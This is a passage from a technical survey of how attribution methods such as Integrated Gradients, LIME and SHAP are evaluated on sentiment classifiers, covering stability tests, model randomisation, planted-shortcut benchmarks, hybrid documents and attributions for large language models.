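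On SST-2, LIME has the highest comprehensiveness but is less stable than every method except gradient times input and random scores. This instability may have little to do with how LIME responds to synonyms. LIME works from randomly altered copies of the text, so its scores can vary even between two runs on the same review. A search for the worst case will pick up this variation, and the same kind of search pushes the correlation for random scores below zero.

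The same paper's noise test ranks the methods differently. On SST-2 with BERT, the noise needed to flip the prediction was 0.55 for words chosen by the gradient, 0.71 for words chosen by Integrated Gradients and 0.85 for random words. Picard and colleagues' argument about linear models predicts this advantage for the gradient.

#### When the scores should change

A model's reasoning can change even when its output doesn't. The classifier from the earlier example scores a review 1 if it contains "superb", "wonderful" or both. For "superb, wonderful film", Integrated Gradients gives "superb" and "wonderful" ½ each. If we replace "wonderful" with "marvellous", a word that has no effect on this classifier, the output is still 1, but "superb" gets a score of 1 and "marvellous" gets 0.

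The large change in the attribution is correct, because deleting "superb" had no effect on the output before the swap but lowers it from 1 to 0 afterwards. Carton and colleagues' results suggest that reviews are often redundant in this way, so this may be common. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that either the attribution method or the model could cause a poor stability result.

Measuring the effect of deleting each word before and after the swap can help explain why the scores changed. If the deletion effects change along with the scores, the model probably now depends on different words. If they stay the same, the attribution method is the more likely cause. This check has the same faults as other deletion tests, but the two texts are nearly identical, so some of the distortion should affect both equally.

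### Edits that flip the prediction

Manna and Sett test the opposite requirement, adversarial sensitivity, with three kinds of small edit meant to flip the prediction:

- **Word swaps.** They rank the words by the effect of removing each one, then try 50 replacements for each word in turn, keeping the replacement that changes the prediction most. Limits on similarity keep the new text close to the original.
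- **Misspellings.** They rank the words by the effect of replacing each with an unknown token, then alter characters in the highest-ranked words.
- **Names and numbers.** They change names, places or numbers, which should not affect the label.

They keep an edited text only if the model gives the new label a probability of at least 70 per cent. They avoid using gradients to choose edits, because this could bias a comparison that includes gradient methods.

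A form of Kendall's τ measures how similarly two attributions rank the words. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. This version also handles ties and lists of different lengths, since an edit can change how many tokens a word has. The distance between two rankings is (1 − τ)/2, which is 0 if they are identical, 1 if they are fully reversed, and 0.5 on average if they are unrelated.

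Manna and Sett scored six methods on two fine-tuned models, BERT and DistilBERT. The table shows the results for BERT on SST-2. They ranked the methods separately for each of the three kinds of edit, then found the overall ranking that disagrees least with those three. They did the same for comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

| Method | Word swaps | Misspellings | Names, numbers | Place | Compr. | Suff. | Place on deletion |
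|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, with multiplication | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 3 |
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 1 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients, no multiplication | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 6 |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 4 |

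The full version of Integrated Gradients, which multiplies by the input as Sundararajan and colleagues specified, comes first. Every method's place differs between the two rankings, an inconsistency that Manna and Sett stress. However, the same three methods take the top three places in both, so a developer rejecting the worst half would reject the same methods under either ranking.

Comprehensiveness and distance after word swaps conflict most clearly for the gradient and gradient times input. With DistilBERT on SST-2, the gradient has more than twice the comprehensiveness of gradient times input (0.37 against 0.17), but its distance after word swaps is only 0.18, compared with 0.71.

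The column for names and numbers may be based on very few sentences. The models' accuracy on SST-2 was above 99 per cent after these edits, higher than before them, so the figure presumably covers only sentences the model originally classified correctly. Fewer than 1 in 100 of those predictions flipped, which would be about ten pairs at most in SST-2's full test set of 1,821 sentences.

#### The effect of plus and minus signs

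Distances well above 0.5 mean that the two rankings tend to be opposites, though the model's reasoning could change without reversing the ranking. The reversal probably occurs because the scores explain the predicted class, and the edit changes that class.

Suppose a classifier starts with a probability of 0.50 for "positive", adds 0.30 for "superb" and subtracts 0.10 for "slow". It then gives "slow, superb film" a probability of 0.70. Replacing "slow" with "sluggish", for which it subtracts 0.55, lowers the probability to 0.25, so the prediction becomes "negative".

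| Scores explain | "Slow" or "sluggish", before and after | "Superb", before and after | "Film", before and after | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted class | −0.10, 0.55 | 0.30, −0.30 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| "Positive" both times | −0.10, −0.55 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Size only, without signs | 0.10, 0.55 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0, 0 | 0.33 |

The same classifier applies the same rule in all three rows, and the edit changed the effect of only one word. Yet the distance is 1 in the first row because every sign reverses when the predicted class changes. Manna and Sett define a score as a token's importance for the prediction, which matches the first row. This would favour signed methods such as LIME, SHAP and the full version of Integrated Gradients over the plain gradient, whose scores have no sign.

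Their results on AG News, a dataset of news articles in four classes, support this explanation. With more than two classes, evidence against the old class isn't necessarily evidence for the new one, so the signs should reverse less consistently. For the full version of Integrated Gradients with BERT, the distance falls from 0.76 on SST-2 to between 0.52 and 0.56 on AG News, close to the 0.5 for unrelated rankings. Explaining the same class before and after each edit would remove this effect.

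The study also has no random ranking for comparison. Integrated Gradients without multiplication has a distance of 0.50 to 0.58 for every model, dataset and kind of edit. Manna and Sett call this moderate sensitivity, but random scores would give roughly the same distance. In their tests, this version's scores were also almost uncorrelated with the effects of leaving out single words. A high distance is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, and a low one is a warning sign mainly for signed methods.

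### Randomising the model

An attribution should also depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this on images by replacing a network's trained parameters with random ones and, separately, by training a network on randomly assigned labels. If the highlights stay the same after either change, they can't be describing what the original network learned. The researchers liken methods that fail these tests to an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using a classifier.

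*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that many methods produced sensible-looking highlights of a handwritten zero for a network trained on random labels, although the network could do no better than guess. Only two of the methods fully passed both checks. The results also depended on how researchers compared the highlights, because highlights that looked much the same to the eye differed on some numerical measures.

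Integrated Gradients looks much more responsive to the model when its scores keep their signs. Yeh and colleagues randomised the final layer of an image classifier and compared the scores before and after. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.18 with signs and 0.61 without.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that the conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text, and that methods that multiply by the input produce similar scores whatever the model's parameters are. With an all-zero baseline input, doubling the length of a word's embedding doubles its Integrated Gradients score if the average gradient is unchanged. Some of the same words will therefore tend to get high scores in two models that share an embedding table, even if the models have learned different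 things.

#### Sentiment classifiers with a random final part

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, applied two randomisation tests to four Transformer encoders. They trained each classifier twice from different random starting values and compared the two copies. They also compared the first copy with a version whose final layers had random weights. They used 1,000 test texts from each dataset. For Integrated Gradients, they used 50 steps, the unknown token as the baseline input and L2 pooling, which drops the sign.

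They compared the top quarter of tokens in the two attributions, dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. For a 20-word sentence, each set has five words. If the sets share three words, the overlap is 3/7, or 43 per cent. If they share four, it is 67 per cent. Two random sets would overlap by about 14 per cent.

The table gives the average overlap for Integrated Gradients in per cent on the three sentiment datasets. The headlines come from financial news.

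| Encoder | SST-2, two trained copies | SST-2, trained and random | IMDb, two trained copies | IMDb, trained and random | Headlines, two trained copies | Headlines, trained and random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 53 | 49 | 65 | 37 | 46 | 41 |
| RoBERTa | 37 | 45 | 36 | 75 | 35 | 40 |
| DistilBERT | 71 | 60 | 82 | 63 | 68 | 55 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 50 | 49 | 68 | 51 | 51 | 49 |

Word scores from two trained copies of a model should be much more similar than scores from a trained model and a random one. On SST-2, however, the difference for BERT is only 4 points, and for RoBERTa the trained and random models' scores are the more similar pair. The RoBERTa figures for IMDb are a special case because the random model seems to have given almost every review the same label.

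Averaged over these datasets and a fourth that isn't about sentiment, the overlap for Integrated Gradients is 56 per cent between trained copies and 50 per cent between trained and random models. For the plain gradient, the figures are 68 and 69 per cent, so training makes no visible difference to which words score highest. Kernel SHAP separates the two cases much better, with 65 and 29 per cent.

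#### How random was the random model?

The random models were only partly random. Zafar and colleagues randomised the layers on top of the encoder and left the encoder's weights alone, so most of the network was the same in both versions. The random models' accuracy suggests that they still responded strongly to sentiment. On SST-2, the random version of BERT was right 21 per cent of the time, whereas a two-class model that guesses is right about half the time. The random BERT must therefore have been separating positive from negative sentences and giving them the wrong labels. Swapping its two labels would raise its accuracy to 79 per cent.

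A faithful attribution for such a model might well highlight "superb", as it would for the trained model, but the word now counts towards "negative". On a sentence that both models classify as positive, "superb" would support the trained model's prediction but oppose the other model's. Kernel SHAP's signed scores can show this reversal, but L2 pooling hides it, so the large gap between SHAP and Integrated Gradients may be partly a result of the pooling.

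Zafar and colleagues also report that attributions beat random rankings in a deletion test even on the random models. For the random version of BERT on SST-2, removing 43 per cent of the tokens in the order Integrated Gradients gave changed the prediction, compared with 49 per cent in random order. They count this as a failure and recommend comparing deletion scores with those for untrained models.

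But a random classifier still responds to some words more than others, and a faithful method should find those words, so beating a random ranking on such a model is a success for the attribution method. The result does show that a good deletion score doesn't mean the classifier has learned something sensible.

### Two training runs, two explanations

The trained copies agreed on 93 to 96 per cent of predictions on SST-2 and 97 to 98 per cent on IMDb. But with Integrated Gradients on SST-2, their top words overlapped by 37 to 71 per cent, or roughly three or four words in five for a 20-word sentence. In one example using the plain gradient, both copies of a classifier called a sentence positive, but their six top tokens had only "at" and "yarn" in common.

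Implementation invariance applies only to networks whose outputs always match, so this comparison is not a strict test of it, although Zafar and colleagues present it as one. The copies usually choose the same label, but they disagree on some texts and can assign different probabilities on the rest. Their outputs may also differ along the path from the baseline input to the text, which Integrated Gradients uses to compute its scores.

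Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom, so if the two models' scores differ by more than the approximation error, the models compute different functions. The low overlap therefore does not show that the method violates the axiom, and it may accurately reflect that training produced two different classifiers. Suppose one copy relies on "superb" and the other on "wonderful". They will agree on every review that contains both words, but faithful attributions for the two copies will have no top word in common. Zafar and colleagues suggest this kind of redundancy as one possible cause of the low overlap.

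However, the result limits what a user can conclude from an attribution. If "yarn" gets a high score in one copy and a low one in another, each score is a fact about that copy, not about sentiment or about what any good classifier would use. If a company retrains its classifier every month, the explanations for old reviews may change even when the predictions stay the same.

Two copies are too few to show how much the scores vary. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) describes fine-tuning 200 models with identical settings but different random seeds. It keeps only the models with similar accuracy and the texts they all classify the same way, then scores the words using layer-wise relevance propagation. The resulting range of scores for each word could show which words matter in nearly all the models and which matter in only some.

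*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) compares fine-tuned language models for French news articles with a simpler model whose training always converges to the same solution. Changing the random seed can't change such a model's explanations, although changing the training data still can.

*More Than Words* (2021) repeats Zafar and colleagues' tests with one score per sentence instead of one per token. For Integrated Gradients, sentence scores usually made the explanations of two trained copies more alike, but they did worse than token scores in the comparison with a random model. Sentence-level explanations may well be more stable because they are less specific. If two classifiers rely on different words in the same sentence, both explanations will highlight that sentence.

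### Attributions that pass for the wrong reasons

A good result on one of these tests can mislead, as it does for the plain gradient. In Yin and colleagues' BERT tests on SST-2 and Yelp, it was the most stable existing method, with a correlation of 0.85 on SST-2. But its scores also changed little when an edit flipped the prediction, and its top words for a trained model overlapped as much with a random model's top words as with a second trained copy's. The lack of signs in its scores may explain part of this, but we would also expect this pattern if the scores depended heavily on the text and only weakly on the learned classifier.

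Random scores, by contrast, change completely when the model changes, so they would pass a randomisation test. They would also get a distance of about 0.5 on flipped predictions. They fail only when an edit should leave the scores unchanged. Running all three kinds of test therefore catches methods whose scores never change as well as those whose scores change every time.

A wrong attribution can still pass all of these tests. If we reversed the sign of every score from a faithful method, the words that most support the prediction would rank last. But rank correlation, Kendall's τ and max-sensitivity stay the same when both attributions being compared are reversed. The reversed method would therefore be exactly as stable under synonym swaps, and exactly as responsive to flipped predictions and randomised models, as the original, even though it would give the wrong direction for every word's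 effect on the prediction.

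## Do attributions find the right words when the answer is known?

Tests that change the input or the model don't compare attribution scores with a correct answer. Researchers can create one by inserting a made-up word into training reviews and letting it decide the label. They then know which word a successful classifier has to use, so they can check the scores without judging whether the explanation looks sensible or deleting anything. The test texts also resemble the training data, which contains the made-up word.

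### Planting a word that decides the label

The Google researchers behind *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* turned this idea into a six-step procedure:

1. Choose a type of shortcut to look for, such as a single word that determines the label.
2. Copy some reviews, insert artificial tokens such as "#0" and "#1" at random positions, and label each copy as the shortcut dictates, whatever the review says. Add the copies to the original training data, which makes it 20 per cent larger. Build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
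3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and a control classifier of the same design on the original data.
4. Check that the first classifier gets almost every shortcut text right and that the control does no better than guessing.
5. Compute attributions for the shortcut texts.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

The researchers planted three types of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token, "#0" or "#1", determines the label. In the second, "token in context", the same tokens determine the label only if another artificial token is also present. In the third, "ordered pair", both "#0" and "#1" appear, and the one that comes first determines the label. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also inserted single planted tokens into ordinary reviews without changing the labels, so a lone token carries no information about the label.

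The classifiers learned to use the shortcuts. Across SST-2, IMDb and a dataset of toxic comments, BERT classified an average of 99.9 per cent of the shortcut texts correctly, while the controls got 50 per cent right. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by no more than 0.6 points, so the classifiers had also learned sentiment.

Precision is the share of planted tokens that rank in the top k, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. The mean rank measures how far down the ranking one must go to find them all. For example, the ordered pair makes the text "A dull film #1 with no surprises #0" positive. If an attribution ranks "#1" first, "dull" second and "#0" sixth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 6.

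The classifier may still use words other than the planted token. In "A superb film #1", the planted token and "superb" both point to "positive", so a faithful attribution might reasonably split the credit between them. The researchers therefore repeated the test with shortcuts that always contradicted the review's original label, so that the classifier could be right only if the planted token overrode everything else. The results were very similar.

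### What Integrated Gradients found

The table gives precision for the two sentiment datasets. Integrated Gradients explains the raw output score with 100 steps unless the row lists a different setting, and LIME uses 3,000 altered texts.

| Model and method | SST-2, single | SST-2, in context | SST-2, ordered | IMDb, single | IMDb, in context | IMDb, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
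| BERT, Integrated Gradients, padding | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients, mask | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, same, explaining the probability | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| BERT, gradient, L2 pooling | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
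| LSTM, gradient, L2 pooling | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, random ranking | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With the LSTM, Integrated Gradients almost always ranks a single planted token first. With BERT and the zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended, it does so in only 29 per cent of SST-2 sentences, although the token decides the label. The mask token is a better baseline for BERT, but Integrated Gradients is still well below the plain gradient in precision in five of the six columns. Explaining the probability instead of the raw score lowers its precision further.

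With the zero baseline, Integrated Gradients tends to rank the tokens it misses near the bottom of the list. Its mean rank for single tokens on SST-2 is 16. Since 29 per cent of the tokens were in first place, the rest must have averaged about 22nd, close to last in sentences that average 20 tokens. On IMDb, the same arithmetic puts the missed tokens at about 255th, again near the bottom. The ranking runs from the strongest support for the prediction to the strongest opposition, so the method probably gave these tokens large scores with the wrong sign. A developer who looked only at the top of the list would miss them.

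With BERT, gradient times input and zero-baseline Integrated Gradients have the same precision in every column. Chrysostomou and Aletras had also found the two methods almost equal in deletion tests on BERT.

No method is best in every case. The plain gradient is the best choice for BERT, but with the LSTM it tends to find one token of a two-token shortcut and rank the other low. Gradient times input does well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. Even with the same model and dataset, a method that scores perfectly on a single-token shortcut can do poorly on a two-token one. On IMDb, for example, gradient times input falls from 1.00 to 0.35. The researchers conclude that a developer should first decide what kind of shortcut to look for, then test which method finds it in that kind of model.

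All these figures come from a single training run per model. Zafar and colleagues found that two trained copies of a classifier can have quite different top-ranked words, so some of the smaller differences might not appear in a second run.

The gradient's near-perfect precision on BERT is also in tension with Zafar and colleagues' finding that its top words barely depended on training. A token absent from the original reviews might get large gradients just because it is unusual. Computing the control classifier's gradients on the same texts would help test this. If the planted token ranked first in the control classifier too, its high rank would be weak evidence of what the other classifier had learned.

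### Making the rest of the text useless

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, wanted a stronger guarantee that a model uses the planted feature. They had checked an earlier image dataset in which the background always matched the label, and found that a model could do well using the background alone, the animal alone or both. This means a model may not rely on a feature even if that feature perfectly predicts the label.

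They solve this by weakening all the other clues. They keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 70 per cent for r = 0.7 and 50 per cent for r = 0.5. They then add a feature that depends on the new label. Apart from luck on a finite test set, any accuracy above the limit must come from that feature.

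Most of the study concerns photographs of birds, and its results for gradients, LIME and SHAP all come from those images. It didn't test Integrated Gradients. Its text results cover only attention weights and rationale models, which select some words and then classify the text using those words.

Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled 12,000 beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. An LSTM with attention classified over 97 per cent of the test reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. If attention weights were faithful attributions, nearly all the weight should have fallen on articles. In the first run, articles got 8.6 per cent of the weight, slightly more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words. Over eleven runs, they got an average of 10.3 per cent.

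In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were all the same randomly chosen word. When the informative articles were in the second half, they got 12.0 per cent of the attention on average and the uninformative ones got 12.6 per cent. When the informative articles were in the first half, they got 15.9 per cent and the uninformative ones got 5.9 per cent, but with a standard deviation of about 26 points between runs.

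An LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words before the attention layer weighs them, so a high weight on "beer" may reflect information from the "the" before it. This could explain the result, but it doesn't help someone who reads the weights as scores for individual words.

The rationale models did much better. In the simple version, nearly all of them selected articles about as well as possible. In the harder version, they still selected almost nothing but articles, but some of those articles were useless, and a reader would wrongly conclude that they had affected the prediction.

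The guarantee makes the test less realistic. After the relabelling, sentiment no longer predicts the label, so the network detects articles rather than sentiment. The Google researchers' classifiers still do the ordinary task, so they model the debugging problem more closely, though with less control.

### Joining sentences of different classes

Another approach is to build the known answer into the input, without changing the classifier. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, split Yelp reviews into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. They ran a classifier on each document and found the word that an attribution method scored highest for the predicted class. If the classifier predicts "positive" and the word comes from a positive review, the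 method gets a hit.

The sentences stay grammatical, unlike the text left after a deletion test, though the document as a whole makes no sense. The known answer is only approximately right, because a sentence from a positive review may be neutral or may complain about the parking. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer will sometimes be misleading. They advise caution about the absolute scores but consider comparisons between methods valid.

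The table gives the share of hits for three of Poerner and colleagues' five network types. A GRU is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. All the gradient-based methods shown explain the raw output score, and Integrated Gradients uses a zero baseline and 50 steps. LIMSSE is their variant of LIME, which runs the classifier on short stretches of the text.

| Method | GRU | LSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
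| Random word | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Gradient, L2 pooling | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 pooling | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gradient times input | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients, standard | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Occlusion | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| LIMSSE | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Picking a random word scores about 0.7, because a document that the classifier labels positive usually contains more positive sentences than negative ones. With the LSTM, standard Integrated Gradients therefore scores halfway between chance and perfect. It is clearly better than chance in all three networks, but worse than LIMSSE and no better overall than gradient times input. With L2 pooling, Integrated Gradients is hardly better than picking a random word.

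#### TextFocus

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) refined this test in *TextFocus*. They build a "mosaic" by joining, in random order, an equal number of sentences from a target class and from other classes. They use only sentences that the classifier classifies correctly on their own, so it has presumably found evidence for the label in each. When they compute attributions for the target class, positive scores should fall in the target sentences and negative scores in the others.

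The TextFocus score is the share of the total attribution that falls where it should, after adjusting for sentence length. Suppose the target class is "positive" and the mosaic is "A superb film" followed by "A dull mess". An attribution gives the words 0, 0.6 and −0.1 in the target sentence, and 0.1, −0.5 and −0.3 in the other. The correctly placed scores add up to 1.4 and the misplaced ones to 0.2, so TextFocus is 1.4/1.6, or 0.88. (This counts negative scores by their size. The published formula adds them with their minus signs, which would give a score of 1 here despite the errors, so it presumably contains a slip.)

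Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on versions of DistilBERT fine-tuned for SST-2, IMDb and a set of tweets labeled with six emotions. Each mosaic combined four sentences, or two reviews for IMDb.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, unknown-token baseline | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

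The paper rates Integrated Gradients the best method overall, taking computing time into account. But it wins clearly only on the emotion task. On the two sentiment tasks it roughly ties with LIME, ahead by 0.016 on SST-2 and behind by 0.022 on IMDb. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.51 on a DistilBERT with random weights, so its good results depend on what the classifier has learned.

The failure of the other four methods is harder to accept. Without added noise and with enough samples, Gradient SHAP should approach Integrated Gradients with the same baseline, since both average gradients along the same line. Mariotti and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients did quite well with every baseline they tried. A near-chance score for Gradient SHAP therefore suggests too much noise or too few samples rather than a basic fault. DeepLIFT was among the best methods on hybrid documents, though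 with other networks. The best of the six methods may therefore have been compared with only one other that was working properly.

### Why the verdicts differ

Integrated Gradients does better than the gradient on DistilBERT in TextFocus, while the gradient does better on BERT in the shortcut tests. Much of this conflict arises because the two studies used different versions of the gradient. Mariotti and colleagues averaged the embedding numbers. The Google researchers found that this version did badly on BERT too, with a precision of 0.38 to 0.44 on the sentiment data, and that the gradient with L2 pooling did best.

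That winner could hardly do well on TextFocus, because L2 pooling makes every score positive, so everything in the non-target sentences counts as misplaced. Half the sentences are non-target and contain equally strong words, so the result will be close to 0.5. The L2 gradient shows the same weakness on the hybrid documents, where it does no better than picking a random word. In a shortcut text, however, the planted tokens outweigh all other evidence, so a method can find them by the size of their scores alone. The shortcut result is therefore relevant to someone looking for a suspicious word, but explaining a mixed review also requires signs to show which way each word pushes the prediction.

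The tests also differ in how precise an attribution must be. TextFocus gives full credit for a score anywhere in the right sentence. An attribution that gave "a", "superb" and "film" 0.2 each, and "a", "dull" and "mess" −0.2 each, would get a perfect 1 without identifying which words mattered. The shortcut test gives no credit for highlighting a neighbour of the planted token. Integrated Gradients could therefore be good at finding the right sentence but poor at finding the right word.

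The choice of baseline may explain part of the remaining difference between the two studies. Mariotti and colleagues used the unknown token because it gave Integrated Gradients its best scores on their own test, and the Google researchers didn't try that token with BERT. Switching from zero to the mask token had already raised precision on single tokens in SST-2 from 0.29 to 0.71. The two studies don't show how Integrated Gradients would compare if both had used the same model and settings.

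### From planted words to ordinary sentiment

Some natural shortcuts resemble the planted ones. The Google researchers cite work showing that when a review contains an explicit rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT classifiers trained on IMDb largely ignore the rest of the review. The tokens of a rating matter only together and in the right order, much like an ordered pair. A method that can't find "#1 … #0" in BERT is unlikely to find ratings reliably.

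Unlike a planted token, which always means the same thing, "good" can count for or against a review depending on a "not" several words earlier. Reviews also contain many weak clues, and no single one has to matter most. Attributions may therefore be less precise on ordinary reviews. Precision already drops from one planted token to two, and two tokens with a fixed rule are still much simpler than a sentence with a negation and a concession.

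Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, object that earlier planted-token studies cover only extreme cases, and use actors' names instead. They took short extracts from IMDb reviews and replaced actors' names in a few of them, so that one actor appeared only in positive extracts and another only in negative ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the extracts.

When the names appeared in 0.3 per cent of the training extracts, inserting the "negative" actor lowered accuracy on positive test extracts from 84 to 54 per cent, and inserting the "positive" actor lowered accuracy on negative ones from 70 to 33 per cent. When the names appeared in 1 per cent of the training data, GPT-2 misclassified every test extract containing the actor associated with the opposite label. Even at a frequency of 0.1 per cent, an actor whose extracts matched the label only 80 per cent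 of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points.

These names are closer to the shortcuts a developer might meet in real data, but they make the correct attribution less certain. At 0.3 per cent, GPT-2 still classified many extracts correctly despite a misleading name, so the name shouldn't necessarily rank first in all of them. Counting how often the name ranks first would then lower a faithful method's score when other words had influenced the model more.

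There is also some evidence that a classifier processes shortcuts differently from the rest of a text. Eshuijs and colleagues replaced the "negative" actor with a random name, then copied into GPT-2 a few internal values from its run on the original name. These values came from an early layer and a handful of attention heads, the units that move information between words. Copying them reproduced more than half of the name's effect on positive extracts. They conclude that these heads push GPT-2 towards a label before it has processed the whole input. If ordinary sentiment depends more on combining words across the sentence, a method could correctly identify a planted name's influence and still misjudge how much each word contributes in "not as good as I had hoped".

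A method's failure to find a planted word is therefore more informative than its success. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers train a model that must use a known feature and check that their attribution method finds it before applying the method to the real model. A company worried about actors' names could plant some at several frequencies and swap each for a neutral name to measure its effect in each review. It could then check whether the attribution scores rise and fall with those effects, which is a fairer test than expecting the name to score highest every time.

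## Do the findings hold for large language models that classify sentiment?

Most of the classifiers discussed so far were fairly small networks, trained or fine-tuned to choose between two labels. A developer can now ask a general-purpose language model for the label instead. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) instruct the model to act as a sentiment classifier and answer with only the word "Positive" or "Negative", then give it the text. Integrated Gradients can explain such an answer, but it explains a different output, divides the credit among different tokens and requires a different amount of computation than it does for the smaller classifiers. Three papers from 2026 test Integrated Gradients on large generative models, two of them on sentiment, and each proposes a rival method.

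### Explaining the next token

A generative model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw output score, or logit, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To explain the answer "Positive", one can attribute either that token's logit or its probability to the input words. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, chose the logit for their method because the gradient of the probability is close to zero when the model is very confident. They concede that this misses words that make "Positive" more likely by lowering the logits of competing tokens.

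Explaining the logit of "Positive" alone can also credit words that don't affect which label the model chooses. Suppose that, compared with the baseline input, a review raises the logit of "Positive" from 10 to 13 and the logit of "Negative" from 10 to 12. The Integrated Gradients scores for "Positive" add up to 3, but its lead over "Negative" grew by only 1. A word that raises both logits equally gets a positive score even though it favours neither label. Explaining the difference between the two logits avoids this. Because Integrated Gradients satisfies the linearity axiom, the scores for the difference are the scores for "Positive" minus those for "Negative".

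The instructions in the prompt receive attributions too. Suppose the probability of "Positive" is 0 for a blank prompt, 0.50 with the instructions alone and 0.95 with the instructions and the review. If the baseline input blanks the whole prompt, the scores add up to 0.95, and much of that will probably go to the instructions, because the model would not answer "Positive" without them. If the baseline keeps the instructions and blanks only the review, the instructions score zero and the scores for the review's words add up to 0.45. The second baseline is more suitable for finding out which words of the review mattered.

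Formatting tokens can also receive high scores. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, tested two other attribution methods on prompted models and found that the top-scoring tokens were often structural ones, such as the marker that opens the prompt. They note that these tokens are necessary for the model's internal processing. The high scores may therefore be accurate, but they give a reader no information about the review.

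Integrated Gradients needs access to the model's weights and a backward pass through the network for every step. Huang and Chan used only 16 steps, but explaining one IMDb review with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still took 6.45 seconds on average, compared with 0.63 seconds for gradient times input. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't compute gradients. They can still use occlusion if the service reports probabilities, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) derives another score from output probabilities alone.

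### Deleting words from the review

Jantsch and colleagues ran a deletion test on IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They set the embeddings of selected review tokens to zero, left the rest of the prompt intact and measured the probability of the correct answer. Disruption is the probability that remains when the top-scoring tokens are removed, so lower is better. Recovery is the probability when only those tokens are kept, so higher is better. Both figures summarise results across different numbers of tokens, presumably as percentages of the original probability. The total is recovery minus disruption.

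| Method | Disruption | Recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 84.4 | 85.9 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 84.5 | 84.6 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 82.7 | 84.3 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 81.3 | 92.4 | 11.1 |
| Attention, last layer | 79.7 | 91.6 | 11.9 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 69.3 | 99.5 | 30.2 |

Integrated Gradients beats the random ranking, but two-thirds of its lead comes from recovery. Deleting its top words lowers the probability only 3 points more than deleting random words does. Redundancy in the reviews could explain part of this small difference, but not all of it, because deleting the words chosen by the paper's own method lowers the probability much more. That method passes the target token's output weights backwards through the network.

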